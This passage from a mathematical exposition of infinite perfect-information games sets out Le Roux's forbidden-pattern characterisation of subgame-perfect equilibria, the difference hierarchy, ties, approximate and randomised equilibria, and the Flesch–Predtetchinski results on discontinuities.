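| y, x, z | forbidden pattern with the players' roles exchanged | y |

The last row needs a different game. In the original game, b always stops because he likes z best, and a stops just before him. In the new game, the players keep these preferences, but b's stop leads to x and endless play leads to z. Now b most wants the game to go on forever, a would stop to prevent that, and the five steps apply with the names exchanged.

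So players whose preferences fit this pattern can still have an SPE in some games, but not in every game.

### Le Roux's theorem

Mertens wrote of the move from Nash equilibrium to SPE that "Subgame perfectness is a completely different issue". Le Roux quotes the remark in his 2015 paper, and then settles the issue for a large class of games. Fix finite sets of players and outcomes, and give each player a linear order on the outcomes. The following are equivalent:

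- no two players show the forbidden pattern on any three outcomes;
- every game with these players, outcomes and preferences has an SPE, provided that the set of plays leading to each outcome belongs to the difference hierarchy of the open sets.

One direction of the theorem follows from the proof above. If two players show the pattern, they can play version 1 with those three outcomes while the other players get no turns, and this game has no SPE. Proving the converse, that every game has an SPE when the pattern is absent, takes most of the paper. Le Roux allows infinitely many outcomes too, but then the preferences must also have no infinite ascending chains.

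For Nash equilibria, it was enough that each player's preferences, taken separately, had no infinite ascending chains. The forbidden pattern for subgame-perfect equilibria depends on how two players' preferences combine. In version 1, neither a's ranking nor b's would prevent an equilibrium if both players shared it.

### The difference hierarchy

For a positive whole number n, a set at level n of the difference hierarchy is built from open sets A₀ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ by starting with the largest, removing the next largest, putting back the one after that, and so on. Level 1 consists of the open sets, level 2 of the sets A₁ \ A₀, and level 3 of the sets (A₂ \ A₁) ∪ A₀. In general, a play belongs to the set if it lies in some Aₖ and the smallest such k has the opposite parity to n. The same rule extends the hierarchy to all countable ordinals, with limit ordinals such as ω counting as even.

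For example, suppose the players choose 0 or 1 at each turn, and each 1 presses the switch of a lamp that is off at the start. Let W be the set of plays with exactly one press or exactly three. We can take

- A₀ = the plays with at least four presses,
- A₁ = the plays with at least three,
- A₂ = the plays with at least two,
- A₃ = the plays with at least one.

All four sets are open, because a finite history can show that the players have pressed the switch that many times. A play with three presses first appears in A₁, and a play with one press first appears in A₃. Both indices are odd, so W is at level 4.

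An observer who judges after each move whether the play belongs to W, assuming no further presses, changes the verdict at most four times. At every level, the verdict changes only finitely often on each play. This is because the smallest index k for which the history already ensures that the play is in Aₖ can only fall as the play goes on, and an ordinal can fall only finitely many times. At infinite levels, though, there may be no bound that works for all plays. This happens if the number of 0s before the first press determines how many later presses count, and a play belongs to the set when the counted presses leave the lamp on.

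In a game where the choices are L and R, the set of plays with infinitely many L's is not in the hierarchy. By the Hausdorff–Kuratowski theorem, when there are countably many choices, the hierarchy consists of exactly the sets that are both a countable intersection of open sets and a countable union of closed sets. As shown earlier, this set is a countable intersection of open sets. Suppose it were also the union of closed sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Consider the play that starts with R's until the history rules out F₀, which happens after finitely many turns because F₀ is closed and does not contain the play that continues with R forever. The play then has one L, followed by R's until the history rules out F₁, then another L, and so on. It has infinitely many L's but lies in none of the Fₙ, which is a contradiction.

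For games with uncountably many choices, Le Roux starts from the open sets and repeatedly takes complements and unions of pieces that follow non-overlapping histories. For countable trees, this gives the same sets as before.

The stopping game is very low in the hierarchy. The sets of plays with outcomes y and z are at level 1, and the set with outcome x is at level 2, since it contains all plays except those in which someone stops. Version 1 therefore has no SPE because of its preferences, not because its outcome function is complicated.

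### Layers of outcomes

Without the forbidden pattern, preferences have a simple structure. The outcomes fall into layers, and

- all players rank the layers in the same order;
- within a layer, any two players either agree completely or have exactly opposite rankings.

Suppose that, from worst to best, players 1 and 2 rank five outcomes u, p, q, r, v, and player 3 ranks them u, r, q, p, v. Then the layers are {u}, {p, q, r} and {v}. In version 2 of the stopping game, the layers are {z} and {x, y}. An antagonistic game with linear preferences has a single layer.

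Two outcomes are linked if two players rank them in opposite orders. If players a and b disagree about x and y, and a ranks z between them, then b must also rank z between them, since otherwise their rankings of x, y and z would differ by a rotation. Le Roux uses this fact to show that if x is linked to y and y to z, then x is linked to z. The linked outcomes therefore form groups, which are the layers. No two players disagree about outcomes from different groups, so all players rank the groups in the same order.

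It remains to show that two players who disagree about one pair in a layer disagree about every pair. Suppose a prefers y to x, b prefers x to y, and both prefer y to some other outcome z in the same layer. Then b's ranking is z, y, x. If a's ranking were x, z, y, it would be a rotation of b's, so it must be z, x, y. Since z and y are in the same layer, some player c prefers z to y, which leaves three possibilities:

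- c ranks the outcomes x, y, z, which is a rotation of a's ranking;
- c ranks them y, x, z, which is a rotation of b's ranking;
- c ranks them y, z, x, which is a rotation of a's ranking.

Each case contains the forbidden pattern, so a and b cannot agree that y is better than z. The same argument with all rankings reversed shows they cannot agree that y is worse. Therefore, if a and b disagree about x and y, they also disagree about y and z, and by the same reasoning about any other pair in the layer.

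Conversely, preferences with this structure cannot contain the pattern. In version 1, a and b disagree about x and y and about x and z, so all three outcomes would have to be in one layer. But a and b both prefer y to z, which is impossible for two players with opposed preferences within that layer.

### Partial promises

Backward induction fixes one choice at a time, starting from the end. In an infinite game, Le Roux instead has players rule out some of their choices and leave the rest open for now. He calls the result a quasi-profile, which assigns to each history a non-empty set of choices that the player who moves there may still make. A strategy profile is a quasi-profile with exactly one choice at each history.

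A partial promise cuts the game tree into smaller trees. One contains the plays from the start that use only permitted choices, and another starts after each choice that a player has ruled out. The promises in the proof are rational, meaning that no player will regret them, whatever the players later decide within the smaller games. One can then solve the smaller games separately and combine their SPEs into an SPE of the whole game.

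In version 2, both players rank z last, so b can promise never to stop. In the game that remains, only a has a real choice, between y and x, which the two players rank in opposite orders. She promises to continue, and both strategies are then complete wherever it matters. After any choice that b has ruled out, every play has outcome z, so the players can do anything there.

Ruling out single choices is not enough when endless play produces the outcome that everyone ranks last. Lescanne's escalation game is an example if both players prefer stopping to endless play. Each player wants the other to stop, and no single choice makes endless play certain. But player a can promise to stop at each of her turns while player b promises never to stop. Player b then gets his favourite outcome from every history, and player a's only alternative is endless play, which she ranks last.

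The general proof builds up from games of this kind in four stages.

1. *Two players and endless play.* Suppose both players rank the outcome w last and are opposed about all the others, and w arises only from endless play. Wherever w has become impossible, the remaining game is antagonistic. We solve it by the theorem of the previous section and replace it with its outcome. Wherever b can move straight to his favourite outcome, he promises to do so. Where a can stop only with b's favourite outcome and b has no way to stop, a promises to accept it, as in Lescanne's game. Once no such step applies, b can still stop the game from every history at which w is possible. So a can safely promise never to stop with b's favourite outcome, which is her worst apart from w. This leaves a game with one outcome fewer, and the argument repeats.
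2. *Choices that lead to w for certain.* If some plays become certain to end in w after a finite history, the players promise to avoid these histories. This is what b does in version 2.
3. *Higher levels of the hierarchy.* We can break a more complicated set of plays into simpler pieces that lie behind different histories. We solve the game behind each of these histories, replace it with its outcome, and are left with a game of the kind in stages 1 and 2.
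4. *Many players and many layers.* Take the highest layer that can still occur. Its players form at most two camps, each with a single ranking of the layer, and we treat each camp as one player. We also treat all lower outcomes as a single outcome w. After solving this game, we turn to the histories from which only lower layers are possible, and repeat.

In the example with five outcomes, all three players try to reach v as long as it is possible. Once it is not, players 1 and 2 side against player 3 over p, q and r, and u takes the role of w.

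We can safely treat a camp as one player, because any deviation open to one member is also open to the camp. Treating all the lower outcomes as one is riskier, because the players may care which of them occurs. Le Roux therefore constructs equilibria that end in w only if no outcome of the highest layer is still possible.

The proof establishes a slightly stronger result than the theorem stated above. It requires only that, for each layer, the set of plays whose outcomes lie below that layer be in the difference hierarchy. Within a layer, the set of plays leading to each outcome can be any quasi-Borel set. If there is only one layer, no outcomes lie below it, and the result extends the theorem on antagonistic games with finitely many outcomes to any number of players in two camps.

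### Pareto-optimal equilibria

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if every other possible outcome that some player prefers is worse for another player. With the layer structure, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are exactly the possible outcomes in the highest layer that still contains any. Every player prefers them to anything in a lower layer, and if there are several, some two players have opposite preferences over them.

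Le Roux's construction therefore gives an SPE whose outcome is Pareto-optimal in every subgame. Other SPEs need not have this property. In the third row of the table above, b ranks the outcomes y, z, x from worst to best. The profile σ, in which both players always stop, is an SPE with outcome y, because neither player gains by waiting alone. Both would prefer to continue forever, and Le Roux's construction gives the SPE with outcome x.

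Le Roux and Pauly prove that, for linear preferences without infinite ascending chains, every game with a Borel-measurable outcome function has a Nash equilibrium with a Pareto-optimal outcome exactly when the forbidden pattern is absent. If the pattern is present, the short game described earlier is a counterexample. It is finite, with three possible endings, and its only equilibrium outcome is z, although both players prefer y.

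The pattern has a different effect in each game. The finite game has an SPE but no Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, whereas Version 1 has no SPE but does have a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, with outcome y.

The existence proof for Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria uses the same layers and camps, so it is enough to consider two players who both rank w last and have opposite preferences over the other outcomes. The proof starts with any play that does not end in w and follows it for as long as the opponent of the player to move could punish a deviation by forcing w. If this holds throughout the play, neither player deviates. Otherwise, the proof stops at the first history where the player to move can ensure an outcome other than w. From there, the players can use the strategies from the short determinacy proof for antagonistic games. The player to move secures his or her best guaranteed set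 of outcomes, which excludes w, and the opponent prevents anything better than the worst outcome in that set.

This argument works for all Borel games, while Le Roux's theorem on SPEs is limited to games in the difference hierarchy. The Nash equilibrium may rely on an empty threat to force w, but in an SPE the players must avoid w from every history at which they can.

The theorem also holds for Aumann's strong Nash equilibria, which are profiles from which no group of players can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members. In the finite game above, a and b would both gain by jointly replacing z with y, so its Nash equilibrium is not strong.

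### Ties

Players often receive the same payoff in several outcomes, so a theorem about linear orders leaves out many games. Breaking the ties produces linear orders, and any SPE for those orders is also an SPE for the original preferences. However, the theorem may not apply to the new orders, because breaking ties can create the forbidden pattern.

Suppose a likes x and y equally, likes z and t equally, and prefers x and y to z and t, while b ranks the outcomes x, z, y, t from worst to best. The pattern is absent because it requires each player to rank three outcomes strictly, and a has only two levels of preference. If we break a's tie between x and y in favour of x, she ranks z, y, x and b ranks x, z, y, as in version 1. If we break it in favour of y, she ranks t, x, y and b ranks x, y, t, which is again a rotation.

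Le Roux proves separately that the characterisation still holds for two players and finitely many outcomes when preferences are strict weak orders. So these two players have an SPE in every game whose outcome sets lie in the difference hierarchy, though it may no longer be Pareto-optimal. In an example from Le Roux and Pauly, b moves first and can end the game with z or pass to a. Then a can end it with x or pass back to b, who chooses between t and y.

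- At the last turn, b chooses t, which he likes best.
- Player a therefore ends the game with x, since she likes t less.
- Player b therefore ends the game with z, since he ranks x last.

Both players prefer y to z. Everyone would be better off if the rules did not allow b to choose t.

With three players and ties, the absence of the pattern no longer guarantees an SPE. In Le Roux's counterexample, players a, b and c take turns in that order, and each may stop or continue. The payoffs below represent the preferences in one version of the counterexample.

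| Outcome | When it arises | Payoff to a | Payoff to b | Payoff to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | a is the first to stop | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | b is the first to stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| t | c is the first to stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x | nobody ever stops | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No two players' preferences form the forbidden pattern. Players a and b have no three outcomes that both rank without ties, and neither do players a and c. Players b and c do have three such outcomes, but they always agree on the best of the three and differ only about the order of the other two.

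Suppose the game had an SPE. As before, consider only live histories.

Suppose first that a plans to stop at infinitely many of her turns if everyone keeps continuing. Just before each of these stops, c continues, because y gives him 2 and stopping gives him 1. On the turn before that, b continues for the same reason. So the outcome from a's previous turn is y whether or not she stops there, and the same reasoning applies to the turns before it. Since there is always another stop by a ahead, b and c never stop. Player a can then get 2 instead of 1 by continuing forever.

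Suppose instead that after some history player a always continues. If b planned to stop at some later turn, a would get 1 by stopping on her turn just before and 0 by continuing, so she would stop, contrary to the assumption. Hence b never stops after that history. If c planned to stop, b would likewise get 1 by stopping just before and 0 by continuing, so b would stop, which we have ruled out. Hence c never stops either. But then play never ends and c gets 0, when he could get 1 by stopping.

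Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the game has no SPE. Every way of breaking the ties in these preferences must therefore create the forbidden pattern, since otherwise the game would have an SPE by the theorem for linear orders.

Preferences that leave some outcomes unranked are even harder. Le Roux gives two partial orders on six outcomes that contain the pattern however they are extended to full rankings, even if ties are allowed. Two players with these preferences still have an SPE in every game whose outcome sets lie in the difference hierarchy.

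### Borel games beyond the difference hierarchy

It appears to be an open problem whether Le Roux's theorem for linear preferences extends to all Borel outcome functions. The only doubt is whether the absence of the pattern still guarantees a subgame-perfect equilibrium. We know its absence is necessary because version 1 is a Borel game.

In 2016 Bruyère and colleagues listed the theorem, stated for a low level of the Borel hierarchy, among the known existence results for SPEs. Two years later, Le Roux and Pauly wrote that the precise conditions under which various kinds of equilibria exist are "generally unknown". No proof or counterexample for the Borel case seems to have appeared since. Recent work on SPEs, such as Brice's in 2026, has concentrated on games on finite graphs and how to compute their equilibria.

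Some Borel games beyond the hierarchy are easy. If all players rank the same outcome first, they can head for it from every history at which it is still possible, however complicated the set of plays that lead to it. If there is only one layer, the theorem covers all Borel outcome functions. The difficulty begins when players rank some outcomes in opposite orders but agree that another is bad. The simplest case outside the theorem has two players, an outcome w that both rank last, and two other outcomes that they rank in opposite orders, where w arises from a set such as the plays with infinitely many L's. After any finite history, the players still cannot be sure whether they are heading for w, and any provisional judgment about the play may keep changing forever.

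*A Characterization of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Plays in Borel Games of Perfect Information* may offer a way to extend Le Roux's theorem. For games with Borel-measurable payoffs that take finitely many values, it obtains the set of SPE plays by repeatedly eliminating plays, and an SPE exists exactly when some play survives. To extend the theorem, one would have to prove that a play always survives when no two players' preferences form the forbidden pattern.

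## Approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium

When payoffs are numbers, we can relax SPE as we relaxed Nash equilibrium, by ignoring small gains. For ε ≥ 0, a profile s is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, or ε-SPE, if it is an ε-equilibrium in every subgame. This means that for every history h, every player i and every strategy tᵢ,

fᵢ(pʰ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) ≤ fᵢ(pʰ(s)) + ε,

where pʰ denotes the play that a profile induces from h.

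In the n/(n+1) game, the player can plan to continue 99 times and to stop at every turn after that. This plan pays 0.99 from every history up to the 100th turn and more if she has already continued past it, so it is an ε-SPE for ε = 0.01. A plan to stop only at the 100th turn would be an ε-equilibrium but not an ε-SPE, because if she continued at that turn and then followed the plan, she would continue forever and get 0.

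Flesch and colleagues give two reasons for tolerating small gains from deviating. Players may give up a little profit for stability, and the payoffs in a model are often estimates, so a gain smaller than the likely error means little.

The tolerance does not help in version 1 of the stopping game if the players do not randomise. The payoffs are whole numbers, so for ε below 1 an ε-SPE would be an exact SPE, as with Nash equilibria. The same holds for small enough ε whenever the payoffs take only finitely many values. For such small ε, an ε-SPE can therefore exist without an SPE only if there are infinitely many payoff values or the players randomise.

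### Payoffs that jump in one direction

A payoff is upper semicontinuous if it can jump up in the limit but not drop, and lower semicontinuous if it can drop but not jump up. For example, suppose two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the one who stops gets 1 while the other gets 2. Both payoffs are lower semicontinuous if endless play gives each player 0, and upper semicontinuous if it gives each player 3.

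A game with finitely many players and bounded payoffs has an ε-SPE without randomisation, for every ε > 0, in each of these cases:

- every payoff function is lower semicontinuous, as Flesch and colleagues proved in 2010;
- every payoff function is upper semicontinuous, as Purves and Sudderth proved in 2011.

Neither theorem covers version 1, where a's payoff jumps up and b's drops at the endless play. In 2016 Flesch and Predtetchinski unified the two theorems under a condition they call common preferences at the limit. Roughly, it rules out plays at which one player's payoff jumps up while another's drops.

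Payoffs that jump in opposite directions do not rule out an ε-SPE if the players' interests are also opposed. Le Roux and Pauly show that every two-player zero-sum game with bounded, Borel-measurable payoffs has an ε-SPE. They round the payoffs to finitely many values and apply their theorem on antagonistic games with finitely many outcomes.

Rounding also gives a short proof of the lower semicontinuous case, using the earlier results on weak SPEs:

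1. Replace each payoff by the largest multiple of ε strictly below it. There are now finitely many outcomes, and the payoffs are still lower semicontinuous.
2. By the theorem of Bruyère and colleagues, a game with finitely many outcomes has a weak SPE.
3. With lower semicontinuous payoffs, every weak SPE is an SPE.
4. As with Nash equilibria, an SPE of the rounded game is an ε-SPE of the original.

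The word "strictly" matters in step 1. Suppose ε = 1 and a sequence of plays with payoffs 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converges to a play with payoff 1. Ordinary rounding down would change the payoffs in the sequence to 0 but leave the limit play's payoff at 1, which creates a new upward jump. Rounding strictly down changes the limit play's payoff to 0 as well, so there is no jump.

The 2010 proof predates weak SPEs and works by eliminating plays. It uses lower semicontinuity only once, to show that a player who cannot gain by deviating finitely many times cannot gain by deviating infinitely many times. This step fails with upper semicontinuous payoffs, because a player who deviates infinitely many times may gain from an upward jump in the payoff at the limit.

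### An approximate equilibrium without an exact one

The previous section described a game from Le Roux and Pauly with upper semicontinuous payoffs and no SPE. If player a stops at her n-th turn, both players get 1/2ⁿ. If player b stops at his n-th turn, he gets 1/2ⁿ⁺² and she gets 0. If nobody stops, she gets 2 and he gets 0.

By Purves and Sudderth's theorem the game has an ε-SPE for every positive ε. For ε = 0.01, we can find one by working backward from a late turn:

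- From a's fifth turn on, nobody ever stops. She gets 2, and b could gain at most 1/128 by stopping, which is less than 0.01.
- At his fourth turn b stops, because this pays him 1/64 instead of 0, and 1/64 is more than 0.01.
- Player a therefore stops at each of her first four turns. Waiting would halve her payoff each time, and b's stop would leave her with nothing.
- At his first three turns b continues, since he gets twice as much when a stops next.

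The game ends at once, and both players get 1/2. For ε of 1/8 or more, there is also an ε-SPE in which nobody ever stops, because b never gives up more than 1/8.

As ε shrinks, b's one planned stop comes later. In the limit it disappears, so the approximate equilibria converge to the profile in which a always stops and b always continues. This profile is far from an equilibrium, because a could get 2 by never stopping. The approximate equilibria also depend on using the same ε throughout the game, even though the stakes shrink. Late in the game, b ignores a gain of 1/128 although he has no prospect of anything larger.

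### Randomising in version 1

A randomised strategy assigns to each history a probability distribution over the available choices. Players compare expected payoffs, so the size of the payoffs now matters as well as their order. In version 1, the payoffs to a and b are (−1, 2) if a stops, (−2, 1) if b stops and (0, 0) if neither ever stops.

Solan and Vieille showed in 2003 that this game has an ε-SPE for every ε between 0 and 1. In this equilibrium, player a stops at every turn, and b stops with probability ε at every turn.

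At each of her turns, a gets −1 by stopping. If she waits until her next turn to stop, she expects −1 − ε, because b may stop in between. If she never stops, b will eventually stop with probability 1, and she gets −2. With ε = 0.01, the probability that b has not yet stopped is about 37% after 100 of his turns and less than 1% after 500. Her strategy is therefore exactly optimal.

At each of his turns, b gets 1 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, so his expected payoff is 2 − ε. He could get 2 by always continuing, and the definition allows this gain of ε.

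Flesch and Predtetchinski (2015) explain in *Subgame-perfect ε-equilibria in perfect information games with sigma-discrete discontinuities* why randomising helps. The payoffs are discontinuous only at the play in which nobody stops, and player a cannot reach that play because player b has a small probability of stopping.

### Strong ε-SPE

The threat in this equilibrium is still empty in one sense. If b decides by lottery, the result is "stop" once in a hundred turns. Stopping then gives him a payoff of 1, while ignoring the lottery would give him 2. The definition of ε-SPE allows this loss because it averages the loss over all the results of the lottery.

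Flesch and colleagues propose a stricter concept, the strong ε-SPE, in which every choice that a player makes with positive probability, followed by the player's strategy from then on, must be within ε of the best that player could do. They prove that version 1 has no strong ε-SPE for ε below 1/7.

The proof uses Lévy's zero-one law: as a play unfolds, the probability of an event, given the moves so far, almost surely converges to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not. Take any ε-SPE of version 1 with ε < 1/7, and consider only histories at which nobody has stopped.

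1. *Player b always expects at least 1 − ε.* He can secure 1 by stopping at his next turn.
2. *At each of her turns, the probability that a will ever stop is more than ε.* Suppose it were at most ε. Her stops would then add at most 2ε to b's expected payoff, so by step 1 he would have to stop with probability at least 1 − 3ε. Her own expected payoff would be at most −2(1 − 3ε) = −2 + 6ε. She could get −1 by stopping at once, a gain of at least 1 − 6ε, which is more than ε because ε < 1/7.
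3. *Somebody stops with probability 1.* By the zero-one law, the probability that a will ever stop would converge to 0 along almost every endless play. By step 2 it never falls to ε.
4. *Player b can expect at least 2 − ε by continuing.* Since somebody stops, the payoffs are a mixture of (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), and b's expected payoff is a's plus 3. At her turns she expects at least −1 − ε, because she can get −1 by stopping. So he expects at least 2 − ε there.

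If the ε-SPE were strong, b could never stop, since stopping gives b only 1. Only a would ever stop, which would give her −1, but she could get 0 by always continuing, a contradiction.

With ε = 0, the same argument shows that version 1 has no exact SPE even if the players randomise. A player who randomises in an exact SPE must be indifferent between the choices, but b is not.

Even the strong concept restricts each lottery separately. In the earlier example, a single player chooses L or R forever and gets 1 if she chooses L infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If she tosses a fair coin at every turn, she gets 1 with probability 1, and the result of any single toss doesn't change this, so her strategy satisfies the strong definition with ε = 0. But R is a possible result of every toss, and if she always chose R, she would get 0.

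### A threat that takes forever to carry out

In 2014 Flesch and colleagues constructed a game with bounded, Borel-measurable payoffs that has no ε-SPE for ε below 1/7, even with randomised strategies. At each turn, the player to move either keeps the move or hands it to the other player.

| What happens | Payoff to a | Payoff to b |
|---|---|---|
| From some turn on, a keeps the move forever | −1 | 2 |
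| From some turn on, b keeps the move forever | −2 | 1 |
| Both players move infinitely often | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are those of version 1, except that keeping the move forever replaces stopping. If player a moves first, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy is to keep the move whenever they have it. Player a gets −1, and would get −2 if she handed the move to b. His threat to keep it is not credible, because if he got the move, he would prefer to hand it back and receive 2.

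To show that there is no ε-SPE with ε < 1/7, suppose there is one. The four steps above still apply if we replace "stops" with "ends up with the move forever". So with probability 1 one of the players ends up with the move forever, and b can expect at least 2 − ε at each of his turns by handing the move to a. Since he can lose at most ε by not choosing the best strategy, he expects at least 2 − 2ε at each of these turns.

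- His expected payoff is 2 minus the probability that he ends up with the move. That probability is therefore at most 2ε at every one of his turns.
- If it were ever positive, the zero-one law would make it converge to 1 along some plays in which he keeps the move forever. It cannot exceed 2ε, so it must be 0.
- Whenever b has the move, then, he eventually hands it back, and this depends only on his own choices. If a always hands it over at once, both players move infinitely often and she gets 0. In the ε-SPE she must therefore expect at least −ε.
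- But one of the players ends up with the move, and it is never b. So it is a, and she gets −1, which is a contradiction.

In version 1, b has to stop only once, and he cannot take it back. If he stops with a small probability at each turn, he is certain to punish a eventually, and his expected loss is small. In the hand-over game he has to renew the punishment at every turn, although he would do better each time to end it. For a to fear that he will keep the move forever, there must be a positive probability that he will. But then, on some plays, he would eventually be almost certain to go on punishing her, and would lose nearly 1 by doing so.

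The outcome function is also more complicated than in version 1, where the payoffs are discontinuous at a single play. Here they are discontinuous at every play, because every history can still lead to all three results. The set of plays in which both players move infinitely often lies outside the difference hierarchy, for the same reason that the set of plays with infinitely many L's does.

### How many discontinuities a game can have

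Flesch and Predtetchinski ask at which plays payoffs can be discontinuous while an ε-SPE is still guaranteed to exist. A set of plays is discrete if each play in it has a history that no other play in the set extends. It is sigma-discrete if it is a countable union of discrete sets. When there are countably many choices, a set of plays is sigma-discrete exactly when it is countable.

They prove that a game with finitely many players and bounded payoffs has an ε-SPE for every ε > 0 if the payoffs are continuous outside a sigma-discrete set. The strategies may need to be random, as version 1 shows. The proof reduces any such game to a stopping game, in which the players follow one fixed play and the player to move can leave it for a fixed list of payoffs.

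1. *Round the payoffs.* This leaves finitely many values, and a careful choice of rounding creates no new discontinuities. Every play at which the payoffs are continuous now has a history after which they are constant.
2. *Look for bad histories.* Call a history bad if, for some ε > 0, its subgame has no ε-SPE. If there is a bad history, some choice there leads to another bad history, since otherwise we could combine approximate equilibria of the subgames that follow. So there is at least one play whose histories are all bad. Let Q be the set of such plays.
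3. *Find an isolated play.* Payoffs are discontinuous at every play in Q, because a subgame with constant payoffs is never bad. Q is also closed. If it had no isolated play it would be a perfect set, and a sigma-discrete set cannot contain one. So some play p in Q has a history h that no other play in Q extends.
4. *Reduce to a stopping game.* After h, any choice that leaves p leads to a history that is not bad. We replace the subgame there with the payoffs of one of its approximate equilibria. What remains is a stopping game, where the only question is whether and when to leave p. If every stopping game has an ε-SPE, we can combine it with the equilibria in the subgames, so h was not bad after all.

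We still have to solve stopping games, where we can again assume that there are finitely many payoff values. Flesch and Predtetchinski cut the game off at a late turn by forcing the player there to stop. They then work backward, having players stop when indifferent, and take a limit as the cut moves later. In the limit, at least one player plans to stop at infinitely many turns. If two or more players do, the limit is an exact SPE.

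If only one does, that player may prefer to continue forever, as in version 1, where the limit is again that a always stops and b always continues. The fix depends on the payoffs. If every late stop by the others would give the player more than stopping alone does, the player can safely promise never to stop, which leaves a game with one fewer player. Otherwise, the others can stop with small probability at infinitely many turns where their stopping would hurt that player, as b does in Solan and Vieille's equilibrium.

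Flesch and Predtetchinski also prove a partial converse. Given a set D that is not sigma-discrete, they construct a two-player game whose payoffs are continuous outside D but which has no ε-SPE for small ε. They find a perfect set inside D and embed the hand-over game in it. A player who leaves the embedded game gets −10 and the other gets 5. If both got −10, a player could threaten to leave, which might create an equilibrium.

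The converse, as printed, covers every set that is not sigma-discrete, but it needs a restriction, for example to Borel sets. Mycielski's undetermined game uses Bernstein's split into two sets, each of which is uncountable but contains no perfect set. Every closed subset of either set is therefore countable. The discontinuities of a real-valued function always form a countable union of closed sets, so payoffs that are continuous outside one of these two sets have only countably many discontinuities. The existence theorem then applies, so the converse fails for that set.

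Whether a set of discontinuities is harmless depends little on whether it is dense. The eventually constant plays are harmless even though they are dense, since every history extends to one. With the choices 0, 1 and 2, the plays that never use 0 are nowhere dense, because any history can be followed by a 0, after which none of these plays can be reached. This set is not harmless, because it is perfect and the hand-over game can therefore be built on it.

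### Infinitely many players

The theorem on lower semicontinuous payoffs fails when there are infinitely many players and they cannot randomise. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, each player moves once and either volunteers or waits. A player who volunteers gets 1. A player who waits gets 2 if some later player volunteers, and 0 otherwise.

This game has no SPE, for the same reason as the earlier game in which each of infinitely many players has one turn to stop or pass. Because all payoffs are whole numbers, it also has no ε-SPE in pure strategies for ε below 1. The rounding proof fails because, with infinitely many players, there can be infinitely many different lists of payoffs even when there are only three payoff values.

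Randomising solves the problem here. If every player volunteers with probability ε, then with probability 1 some later player will volunteer. Waiting therefore gives a payoff of 2, and each player's expected loss from sometimes volunteering is only ε. As in version 1, the profile is not a strong ε-SPE, because whoever volunteers loses 1.

Le Roux and Pauly's preprint left open whether upper semicontinuous payoffs guarantee an ε-SPE for countably many players. They offered no conjecture, since the lower semicontinuous case had shown that a result for finitely many players may not carry over to countably many. *A Characterization of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Plays in Borel Games of Perfect Information* settled the question in 2017 by showing that if all payoffs are bounded and upper semicontinuous, an ε-SPE exists for every ε > 0 and any number of players.

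Flesch and Predtetchinski left open the case of infinitely many players with payoffs that are continuous outside a sigma-discrete set. They conjectured that an ε-SPE exists at least when infinitely many players move along every play. Each player could randomise slightly at their first move, so that the play would almost surely avoid the discontinuities.

Minority games have no ε-SPE for small ε, even when players can randomise. Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues (2020) study these games in *Perfect information games where each player acts only once*. Cingiz (2018), in *Games and contests*, describes one in which each player chooses between a safe option that pays 1 and a risky option that pays 2 if only a minority of the players choose it, and 0 otherwise. Cingiz compares this to fashion and stock trading, where people sometimes want to be in the minority.

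With infinitely many players, whether risk-takers are a minority depends on the long-run share of risky choices, which no single player's choice affects directly. In one Nash equilibrium, everyone plays safe, but if anyone took the risk, all later players would take it too. The first risk-taker would then get 0, but so would all the players who carried out this punishment.

Suppose the game had an ε-SPE for some small ε. If, after some history, there were a positive probability that the risky option would not be a minority choice, then by the zero-one law this probability would converge to 1 along some plays. Late players on those plays would expect almost nothing from taking the risk, so they would take it with probability little more than ε. That would make it a minority choice, which is a contradiction. So after every history the risky option is certain to be a minority choice and to pay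 2. But then every player must choose it with probability at least 1 − ε, so nearly everyone takes the risk and it is not a minority choice, which is again a contradiction.

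## Which plays an equilibrium can produce

An existence proof may give only one of a game's equilibria. In version 2 of the stopping game, the steps of the transfer theorem lead only to y, although x is also a Nash equilibrium outcome. To find all the plays that an equilibrium can produce, we need a test that we can apply to a play without listing the strategies that produce it.

### The test for Nash equilibrium

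Suppose that the win/lose games in the transfer theorem are determined and that no player prefers an outcome to itself. Then a play p is the play of some Nash equilibrium exactly when

at every history h along p, the owner of h has no strategy that ensures, from h onward, an outcome he or she prefers to v(p).

One direction does not need determinacy. If the owner of h has such a strategy, then in any profile that induces p, the owner can gain by following p up to h and then switching to that strategy.

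Conversely, suppose p passes the test. As in the proof of the transfer theorem, by determinacy the other players have a threat tₕ against the owner of each history h along p, and these threats make p the play of a Nash equilibrium.

The proof of the transfer theorem must also show that some play passes the test, and this step assumes that preferences have no infinite ascending chains. The test itself works without that assumption but requires determinacy. In Mycielski's undetermined game, neither player can force a win from any history, so every play passes the test, yet the game has no Nash equilibrium.

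In the stopping game the test gives the outcomes we found earlier by comparing strategies:

- Every play with outcome y passes in both versions, even if a first stops at her thousandth turn. Player b has his favourite outcome, and a cannot force x because b might stop.
- Every play with outcome z fails at the empty history, where a can force y by stopping.
- The play with outcome x fails in version 1, because b can force z by stopping. In version 2 it passes. Only y would be better for b, and he cannot make a stop.

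In the three-player deal game, the plays that pass are those with outcome "deal" or "concession". Player 1 can avoid "dropped" by proposing and then giving in after any refusal, and can end a deadlock by giving in.

### Eliminating plays in rounds

An SPE restricts the punishments, because the strategy tₕ must now belong to an equilibrium of the subgame in which the players use it. To know which punishments are available, we would therefore already have to know which plays an SPE can produce in that subgame.

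In *A Characterization of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Plays in Borel Games of Perfect Information*, Flesch and Predtetchinski avoid this circularity by starting with every play as a possible punishment and deleting some plays in each round. They delete a play if some player could do better by deviating, whichever remaining punishment followed. This leaves fewer punishments, so players can secure more by deviating, and further plays are deleted. The method covers Borel-measurable payoffs that take finitely many values.

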